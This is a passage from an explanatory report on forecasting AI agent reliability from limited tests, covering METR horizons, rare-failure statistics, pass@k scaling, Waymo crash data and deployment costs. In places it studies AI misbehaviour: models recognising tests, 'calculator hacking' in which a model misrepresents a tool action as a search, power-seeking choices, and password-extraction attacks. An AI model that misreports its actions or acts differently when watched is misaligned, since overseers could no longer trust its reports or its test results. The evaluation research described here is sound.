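Differences in how OpenAI and METR estimate human time could matter even more. METR describes its two-hour tasks as work that a new hire or freelance contractor with little context could do in two hours. A researcher who already knows the project might need far less time. If OpenAI's estimates assume such a researcher, and a newcomer would take five times as long, the internal horizon of 12 minutes becomes an hour on METR's scale, and the ratio falls from 33 to 6.6. If 20% of the tasks are also impossible, the ratio falls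 to about 2.5. The factor of five and the 20% are invented, but neither is extreme.

METR also says that horizons will probably range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, and a ratio of 33 is about one and a half orders of magnitude. Naam's comparison is therefore stronger evidence against applying METR's horizons directly to research work than against the horizons themselves. Which explanation is right makes little difference to a deployer, because the agent will also face impossible requests and missing context in deployment.

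### Tasks that require judgment

Part of the gap may come from work that requires judgment, which METR has begun to test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless say that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Naam credits METR with recognising that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and working to improve its own.

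### Capability forecasts that were too low

Forecasts of benchmark performance can also be much too low, so these results may not mean that forecasters have been too optimistic about AI in general. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with only a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Extending the trend from 2019 to 2025 would have given somewhat less than 20 hours, so Cotra had already allowed for faster recent growth. In March, Cotra revised the guess to more than 100 hours.

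The result that prompted much of this revision also shows the difference between capability and reliability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks (74%) at least once, but it solved only four of the 19 (21%) reliably. This was a reasonable basis for raising forecasts of whether an AI could do such work at all, but it gave much less reason to expect success on the first attempt.

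### How both errors can occur together

A forecast of usable work based on benchmarks combines an estimate of how far the benchmark horizon will rise with an estimate of how much of that horizon will carry over to the job. One estimate can be too high while the other is too low.

Cotra limited the median forecast of 24 hours to software tasks like those in METR's suite. If the benchmark horizon reaches 100 hours, that forecast will have been about four times too low. But if someone had used it in January to predict the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents would complete half the time in ordinary research, the prediction would have been about 11 times too high, because the internal 50% horizon in October was about 2.2 hours. A forecast of 100 hours would in that case have been right for the benchmark but about 45 times too high for ordinary research.

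Training methods help explain this. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. Benchmarks need such checks too, so they over-represent the kind of task on which training brings the fastest gains. According to Cotra, agents already seemed in March to have horizons of more than 100 hours on some extremely well-specified software projects, such as writing a compiler, compared with the 12 hours that METR had measured on its less precisely specified tasks. Work inside a company is often even less well specified.

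A forecaster can handle this by predicting the benchmark horizon and the ratio between benchmark and internal horizons separately. If the ratio stayed at 33, internal horizons would trail the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months if the benchmark horizon doubles every four months. Naam's figures suggest that the ratio at 80% success has been growing, which would lengthen the delay each year. The rough 50% horizons calculated from OpenAI's data grew much faster than the 80% horizons, doubling every five months, close to the four months assumed here for the benchmark. For now, this makes it easier to forecast when agents will complete half of a given kind of work than when they will complete four-fifths of it.

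## Forecasting rare failures from limited tests

A tester will see many failures from an agent that fails a fifth of its tasks. But if an agent succeeds at least 99.9% of the time, a test of ordinary size may produce no failures, and the tester has to work out what that implies about the agent's true failure rate.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

If a system fails each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, it gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5%:

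p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. Showing a 99% success rate therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, 99.9% takes 3,000, and 99.999% takes 300,000. A perfect score on a benchmark of 500 tasks shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.6%. The same arithmetic explains why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, and it applies to driverless cars' crash records, with miles in place of runs.

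A system has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing such a test. A system with a true failure rate of one in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would complete 3,000 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

If a failure occurs, the tester needs more runs, about 4,700 with one failure and 6,300 with two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying agents trained by reinforcement learning, gives figures for a looser standard. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

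Measuring a failure rate precisely takes far more test runs than showing that it is below a given limit. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% requires ten million runs.

### When test runs do not resemble deployment

The bound applies only to the kind of runs the tester sampled. If 2% of a business's requests involve a type of document missing from the test, and the agent fails on half of those requests, its failure rate in use is at least 1%, even if it passed all 3,000 test runs. A random sample of 3,000 real requests would have included about 60 with these documents, and the agent would have failed on about 30 of them.

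In software engineering, a system's operational profile is the mix of requests and conditions it meets in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that a model's reliability should be assessed for a stated profile, because two users of the same model can face different failure rates. The number of known faults is a poor substitute for the failure rate. In nine large IBM products, about a third of observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

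Runs can also be less independent than they look. Ten attempts at each of 300 tasks make 3,000 runs, but if the agent always passes or always fails a given task, they provide no more information about new tasks than one attempt at each would, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.1%. METR's repeated attempts showed that agents often come close to passing or failing a given task every time.

To make tests more realistic, OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has an unreleased model write a new one (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a test made of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the true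 rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5 after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the test made of earlier prompts.

The simulation's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but the largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. That error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the live product. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

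Tests also need to be realistic because a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Even with realistic sampling, detecting rare failures takes many runs. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

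### Testing where failures are likely

A tester can use fewer runs by oversampling requests that are likely to cause failures, then correcting for the oversampling, a method called importance sampling. For example, suppose 1% of requests involve currency conversion, and an agent fails on 5% of those and on nothing else. Its overall failure rate is 0.05%, so a random sample of 2,000 requests would produce about one failure.

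If half of the 2,000 requests involved currency conversion, the test would produce about 50 failures. The tester has included these requests 50 times as often as they normally occur, so each failure counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is still one in 2,000, or 0.05%, but it is now based on 50 observed failures instead of one.

Kim and colleagues used an algorithm to learn which names and numbers in grade-school problems were most likely to cause failures. For one model and problem, this gave the same precision with 1/156 as many runs. The method saves more runs when failures are concentrated on fewer inputs, so it is least useful for an agent that can fail on any input.

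Other researchers have used related methods to estimate the risk of harmful or wasteful replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sample replies from an unsafe model and reweight them to match the model under test. With 500 samples, they can estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 that a given query produces harmful output.

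In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, and 10% of those produce a much longer one, the chance of a much longer reply is 1%. They estimated the probability of extremely long replies from as few as 200 runs, on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn against treating the results as deployment rates. Estimating a deployment rate requires knowing how often each kind of request occurs in deployment.

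### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts failures that never occurred in the test. The study, mostly by Anthropic researchers, covered models giving out hazardous information and choosing misaligned actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions.

Each query has some probability of producing the behaviour, and that probability is informative even if every sampled reply was harmless. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated this probability from those the model assigned to a specific bad output. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 replies to each query and counted the bad ones.

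Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries most likely to cause a failure. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n meets or exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries can estimate Q(100) and, more roughly, Q(1,000), but a deployer may need Q(100,000).

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, offers a way to extrapolate. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the individual values come from. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel for the score

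ψ = −ln(−ln p)

where p is a query's probability of producing the behaviour. A higher p gives a higher score. In a Gumbel tail, the share S of queries with scores above ψ falls exponentially as ψ rises, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend it to S = 1/n to find the score that one query in n exceeds. Converting that score back into a probability shows that −ln Q(n) is proportional to n^(1/a), a power law in the number of queries.

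In this invented example, the test gives the first two rows and the line gives the rest:

| Number of queries, n | −log₁₀ Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.00 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries, n, cuts −log₁₀ Q(n) by a third, where Q(n) is the riskiest query's chance of causing a failure. In the test of 1,000 queries, that chance was about one in 10,000, so the tester would probably have seen no failures. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the forecast chance rises to about 1.7%.

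The fitted line also gives the share of queries whose probability of producing the behaviour is above a chosen level, and the chance that at least one reply in the whole deployment shows it. That chance can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

### How accurate the forecasts were

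Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. For the chance of at least one bad reply, they went up to 500,000 queries, some of them repeats. They compared the results with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The typical (geometric mean) errors were:

| Behaviour | Forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
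|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous information | Highest probability | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Hazardous information | Share of queries above a set probability | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Hazardous information | Chance of at least one bad reply | 19-fold | 330-fold |
| Misaligned choices | Highest probability | 1.1-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Misaligned choices | Share of system prompts above 50% | 11-fold | 12,500-fold |

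The 47-fold average error combines many good forecasts with some very bad ones. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The line underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

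Forecasts from small tests were less accurate. The typical error in forecasting the highest probability for hazardous information was about 105-fold with 100 test queries and 22-fold with 1,000. For misaligned choices averaged over sets of ten questions, the line's forecasts were hardly better than the bell curve's. The forecasts were also only modestly useful for predicting which of two models would generate the riskiest query for a given budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer.

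When Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5, but these forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000, and popular models receive billions of queries a day. All the experiments drew test and deployment queries from the same source.

### Rare kinds of input

The line can fail even without a change of source if the riskiest kind of query is too rare to appear in the test. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They used it to forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

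Jones and colleagues' forecasts, by contrast, were more often too high. The researchers had a language model write all the queries on a given topic from the same instructions, so those queries were probably more alike than real users' prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum show that if the tail is straight, the standard way of fitting the line to ten points tends to make the forecast slightly too high. A tail that curves upwards, or a test that misses a rare group of riskier prompts, pushes the forecast down.

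They demonstrated the second problem with a game in which a model must not reveal a password. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Fitting a better curve wouldn't solve this, because scores on common prompts may carry little information about scores on rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum instead fine-tuned the model so that its highest scores fell closer to the line. This cut the squared forecast error in the password game about 60-fold and made leaks much less likely. But in a version without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%, which shows that a model can become easier to forecast by becoming less safe.

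### Power laws from repeated attempts

A deployment can also involve many attempts at the same task, as when an attacker keeps retrying a prompt. Earlier experiments found that the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as a power law in k. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that this is surprising, because the chance that a single problem with success rate p remains unsolved (1 − pass@k) is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially in k. They confirmed the exponential fall for individual mathematics problems and for individual prompts meant to elicit harmful replies.

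The power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. The last row below is the average for a benchmark whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which works out at 1/(k + 1):

| Success rate per attempt | Unsolved after 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about 0 |
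| 1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

After 100 attempts, most unsolved problems have a success rate below a few per cent, and after 1,000, below a few tenths of a per cent. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about a tenth as many problems unsolved, because about a tenth as many have success rates that low.

More generally, if the density of problems with a single-attempt success rate p near zero is proportional to p^(b − 1), the share still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−b). Without enough very hard problems, this share does not follow a power law. Every harmful prompt succeeded against Llama 3 8B Instruct within the permitted number of attempts, and the share that had not yet succeeded fell faster than any power law.

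Pass^k follows the same pattern, with success and failure swapped. On the evenly spread benchmark, it averages 9.1% for ten attempts and 1.0% for 100.

In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual way of extrapolating these curves, which is to fit a straight line on log axes. The fitted points come from the same samples, so they aren't independent, and with few samples the slope may not hold at larger k. The researchers instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1, to the problems' success rates, and make more attempts at the hardest problems. In their tests, this predicted results at large k at least as well as earlier methods.

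But the extrapolation depends on the assumed distribution. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n attempts per problem generally don't determine the average result for more than n attempts, however many problems the benchmark has. In 16 attempts, a model will usually fail to solve both a problem it solves once in 500 tries and one it solves once in 50,000. After 1,000 attempts, the first has a 14% chance of remaining unsolved, and the second has a 98% chance.

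Using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem, Singh and Singh calculated how precisely 16 attempts per problem could predict the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000. Even with unlimited problems of the same kinds, the highest share consistent with the results was 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts, the range for the mathematics benchmark with the widest gaps narrowed to about 3%. Testers who want to predict results over many attempts may therefore gain more from extra runs per task than from extra tasks.

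### More use of one model versus larger models

These forecasts extrapolate to more queries (n) or more attempts (k) on the same model, whereas a scaling law for loss extrapolates to larger models. Both relationships can appear as straight lines on suitable axes, but Jones and colleagues' constants a and b describe the riskiest queries for one model, and their method doesn't predict how these constants will change in a larger one.

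No published law appears to relate the rate of rare failures to model size. A researcher could look for one by running the same queries on several sizes of model from one family, estimating Q(n) for each, and fitting the results against size. Schwarzer and Niekum studied eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, but they compared the accuracy of the forecasts, which showed no trend with size, rather than the failure rates.

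OpenAI's simulation comes closer to forecasting across models, because it uses conversations with an old model to predict how a new one will behave. But it requires running the new model, so developers can't use it before they train that model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it did better on 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

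Some failures have no earlier rate to extrapolate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a trend fitted to earlier models could not have predicted it. However, Williams and colleagues found that their simulation would have revealed it before release. Zhao notes that a change to a system's software, configuration or environment can invalidate an earlier reliability claim. A deployer with 3,000 runs without a failure may therefore have to start counting again after replacing the model.

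## Driverless cars: model scaling and crash rates

Researchers have published a scaling law for driving models, and driverless cars have a long public record of failures on the road, so we can use driving to test how much can be inferred about those failures from the scaling law. Much of the data on the models and the failures comes from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in American cities.

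### Waymo's scaling law

A driverless car has to forecast where other road users will go and plan its own path. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), Waymo researchers trained models to do this much as language models are trained to predict text. Each model received five seconds of traffic history, the road layout and the state of the traffic lights. It predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, as a sequence of tokens that each stood for a small movement.

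The data covered 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on seven compute budgets. For each budget they estimated the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach. Those losses followed a power law in training compute plus a floor, the same kind of curve that a language model's loss follows as model size grows. The floor may reflect how unpredictable traffic is, but the researchers suspect that limited data, overlapping training examples and simplified sensor input also contribute.

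With ten times the compute, the best driving model was about 4.3 times as large and used about 2.8 times as many examples. It was roughly one-fiftieth the size of the best language model for the same compute. The researchers suggest that driving models need relatively more data to learn the less common situations.

Loss measures how well a model predicts recorded driving, where its choices don't affect what happens. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to follow a route and tested them in closed loop, with each model controlling a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible paths and a formula picked one for the car to follow. Some of the simulated traffic reacted to the car, so an early mistake could change what happened next.

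The number of failed scenarios fell with pretraining compute along a similar curve that also had a floor. Earlier studies had often found that better predictions of recorded driving didn't lead to better closed-loop driving, but they compared models that differed in design as well as size. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their compute budgets span too narrow a range, little more than two orders of magnitude, to establish a power law for failures. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents the result more broadly, as evidence that data and compute can improve "real-world" performance, although the study included no road tests.

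The curve can't be converted into a crash rate. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had, and the paper doesn't report collisions separately. The researchers also chose the scenarios for being interesting and diverse, so nobody can tell how many miles of ordinary driving they represent. The training data also contain very few serious crashes, which matter most, since 5.6 million miles would include about one crash with a serious injury at the human rate on the streets Waymo uses.

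The mix of data matters as well as the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones. A forecast based only on miles of data would miss that gain.

### Disengagement reports

For years, the best-known measure of progress was how often a human driver took over from the software during tests. California required companies to report these disengagements annually, and commentators ranked companies by miles per disengagement.

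The disengagement rate depends on the human driver and the test location as well as the car. A cautious driver takes over often, including when nothing would have gone wrong. A company that moves its tests from quiet suburbs to a city centre may report more disengagements even if its software has improved.

When human drivers can take over from a car's software, the car's crash record can understate how often the software would crash. *Autonomous vehicles are cost-effective when used as taxis* reports that Waymo's cars had 14 crashes in 2.1 million miles between 2010 and 2016, all of them the other driver's fault. Waymo's simulations predicted that its cars would have caused seven more crashes if the humans had been unable to take over, raising the rate of crashes caused by the software from zero to 3.3 per million miles. A count of disengagements wouldn't have revealed this, because it doesn't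 separate the takeovers that prevented crashes from the rest.

The reports also leave out the most mature systems, because California's Department of Motor Vehicles doesn't require them for cars operating under a deployment permit. Companies logged just over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, while Waymo alone drove about 31 million driverless miles in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area between April and June 2026.

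Supervised driving was a poor predictor of driverless driving at Cruise, Waymo's former rival. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than both human ride-hail drivers and supervised test cars. Cruise's driverless cars crashed considerably more often than both, though they had driven only about 750,000 miles.

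A draft of California's new rules replaced annual disengagement reports with reports of specific incidents, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The state adopted the rules in April 2026. They also require companies to report mileage, according to The Robot Report.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Early crash comparisons made driverless technology look much worse than human drivers, in part because test cars' owners had to report even trivial contact, while people leave many crashes in conventional cars unreported. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California*, which covers 2014 to 2017, found one crash per 42,017 miles for test cars and about one per 500,000 miles for conventional cars. Later studies try to correct for the difference in reporting.

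Kusano and colleagues published two peer-reviewed comparisons of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises them, the 2024 paper covered 7.1 million driverless miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than for human drivers. The 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Di Lillo and colleagues used insurance claims instead, in a peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re in collaboration with Waymo. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims.

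The main independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They put 22% in that category, including 64 crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive.

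Waymo's own record now runs to 271.3 million driverless miles, up to the end of June 2026. In the table below, the counts and intervals are calculated from the published rates and reductions, treating the human rate as exact:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash (Teoh and colleagues) | 203 | 64 | 68% | 60–76% |
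| Any reported injury (Waymo) | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The human crash rate is an estimate, and for injury crashes its uncertainty matters more than the sampling error. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is outside the interval. Waymo also doesn't count a crash as serious until it obtains the police report, so the count of three could rise.

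The choice of comparison matters even more in individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) gives a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes. The two figures measure different outcomes, and Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of the city where its cars drive most.

Reductions also vary widely by type of crash. These are Waymo's figures for crashes with a reported injury:

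| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. Most are probably other drivers running into Waymo's cars, since Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better driving software can prevent only some of those crashes, which limits how far the crash rate can fall.

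Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers has barely changed. It was 80% at 7.1 million miles and is 82% at 271.3 million, though the cities and methods differ. Comparing the latest figures with Waymo's March 2026 edition gives about 27 injury crashes over the 50.7 million miles driven in between, or 0.53 per million miles, down from 0.71 before. But the expected human rate also fell, from about 3.9 to 3.2, because the cars drove more of their miles in places where people crash less. The reduction for the new miles alone was 83%. With only 27 crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.77, so 50 million miles are too few to tell whether the cars improved.

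Nobody outside Waymo can fit these crash rates against model size or compute, because the company pools data from all its software versions. It does this because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to compare.

### The RAND estimate ten years later

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had yet logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Paddock said that even 10 million wouldn't support statistical conclusions about safety.

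Waymo's total in June 2026 was about 200 times that 1.3 million miles. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million miles in early July. Passing that figure doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes no deaths and a system that stays the same. Human drivers at the 2016 report's rate would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo says it still has too few miles to test fatalities separately.

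Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving couldn't supply enough miles before launch. Waymo accumulated most of its miles by running a taxi service. But Paddock's remark about 10 million miles was too pessimistic for less serious outcomes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions are so much more common than serious ones that 6.1 million supervised miles were enough to detect moderate or large differences in their frequency.

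Minor failures are an imperfect guide to major ones. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury, and Waymo has about 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious ones, but there were three. The estimate was too high in this case, but it could be too low for another system.

### Forecasts of deployment and reasons for delay

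Industry forecasts from the same period were far too optimistic. In August 2016, Ford announced that it would have a high-volume driverless car in commercial taxi service in 2021. A month later, Lyft co-founder John Zimmer predicted that autonomous vehicles would provide most Lyft rides within five years. In 2021, Waymo's public driverless service operated only in Phoenix. According to IIHS, it reached San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited basis, Austin in 2024. By July 2026, it was open to anyone in more than ten cities.

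There is no good estimate of how much of the delay each cause explains. Waymo puts most weight on rare situations and the work of proving that its cars can handle them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace driverless experience, because both may mask unfamiliar situations. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that better AI alone isn't enough. Waymo has an interest in this account because it favours the company with the most miles.

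Cost clearly mattered too. When Ford stopped funding its driverless venture Argo AI in 2022, it said that profitable driverless cars at scale were a long way off. Regulation held back some uses more than others. According to the California DMV, the state didn't open its roads to heavy driverless trucks until it adopted new rules in April 2026. Waymo's reliance on detailed maps limits where its cars can go, but its expansion from four cities to more than ten in under two years suggests that mapping wasn't the main obstacle.

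A rare failure, regulatory action and the cost of continuing all contributed to the end of Cruise's robotaxi programme, and their effects are hard to separate. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it found that the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise's owner, General Motors, ended the programme in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it.

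### Lessons for language-model agents

A driverless car repeats one task constantly, miles are a natural measure of its exposure, and outcomes such as a deployed airbag are hard to dispute. An agent that processes one kind of refund all day is similar, but a general-purpose agent isn't, because coding tasks and travel bookings have no obvious common unit of exposure. Driving also has a measured human failure rate for comparison, which most office work lacks.

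Since 2021, federal rules have required companies to report crashes but not miles driven, and a crash rate requires both. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, which published its driverless mileage voluntarily. Companies that run AI agents log ordinary failures and the number of runs, but no comparable rule requires them to publish either.

Supervised testing poses the same problem for AI agents. OpenAI's researchers often stepped in during the longer tasks that their agents completed, so those successes are little guide to how the agents would perform unsupervised, just as Waymo's crash record before 2017 was little guide to how its cars would. Developers could replay each intervention, as Waymo did, to see what the agent would have done without it. For agents that work only with software, this should be much cheaper and more realistic than simulating traffic.

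A deployed system's failure rate also depends on more than its model. Waymo has a separate safety system that checks every path the driving model generates, and staff whom the car can contact for help. It also restricts where its cars operate. Someone deploying an AI agent can similarly block certain actions, require approval for others and limit the agent to familiar requests. Each of these measures can lower the failure rate without changing the model, so even an accurate scaling law for the model would not predict the reduction.

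## What to measure before a deployment decision

A company that picks an AI system by its accuracy can end up with the more expensive one. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 cases to process. When a system abstains, a person handles the case for $5, and each error that gets through costs $200.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9,000 (90%) | 9,400 (94%) |
| Wrong | 200 (2%) | 600 (6%) |
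| Abstained | 800 (8%) | 0 |
| Cost of errors | $40,000 | $120,000 |
| Cost of human review | $4,000 | $0 |
| Total | $44,000 | $120,000 |

System B is four points more accurate but costs 2.7 times as much. It makes 400 more errors than System A and saves $4,000 in review costs, so it is cheaper only if an error costs less than $10.

A correct forecast of accuracy wouldn't help much with the budget, because the cost also depends on how often the system abstains instead of giving a wrong answer. If next year's system gets 94% of 10,000 cases right, the other 600 will cost $3,000 if it abstains on all of them, at $5 each, and $120,000 if it gets them all wrong, at $200 each.

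### Reviewers' mistakes and costly errors

These totals assume that people always get the abstained cases right. If they get a share m of them wrong, A's total becomes $44,000 + $160,000·m, which is $60,000 when m is 10%. At $200 an error, A stays cheaper than B until m reaches 47.5%. B is cheaper when an error costs less than $10/(1 − 2m), which is $12.50 when m is 10% and $20 when it is 25%. When m is 50%, the reviewers add 400 errors to A's own 200. A then has as many errors as B, plus the cost of reviews, so B is cheaper whatever an error costs.

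The company could also have people check the answers a system does give. If reviewers catch every error, a $5 check is worth paying for when the answer has more than a 2.5% chance of being wrong. B's answers are wrong 6% of the time, so checking them all would cut B's total cost from $120,000 to $50,000. But if reviewers caught only 40% of the errors, the checks would cost $50,000 but save only $48,000. Reviewers do miss errors. In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, people often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they recognised as hard.

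Good discrimination makes checking much cheaper. Suppose 400 of B's 600 errors are among the 1,000 answers with the lowest reported confidence. Checking only those answers costs $5,000 and leaves 200 errors, for a total cost of $45,000, almost as low as A's.

A few very expensive errors can reverse the ranking. If two of A's 200 errors cost $50,000 each, its total rises to $143,600, which is more than B's. A test on 500 random cases would distinguish the two systems' ordinary error rates. With 10 errors for A and 30 for B, the 95% intervals are about 1.0–3.6% and 4.1–8.5%. But the test would have a 90% chance of missing both of A's $50,000 errors.

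### The Princeton recommendations

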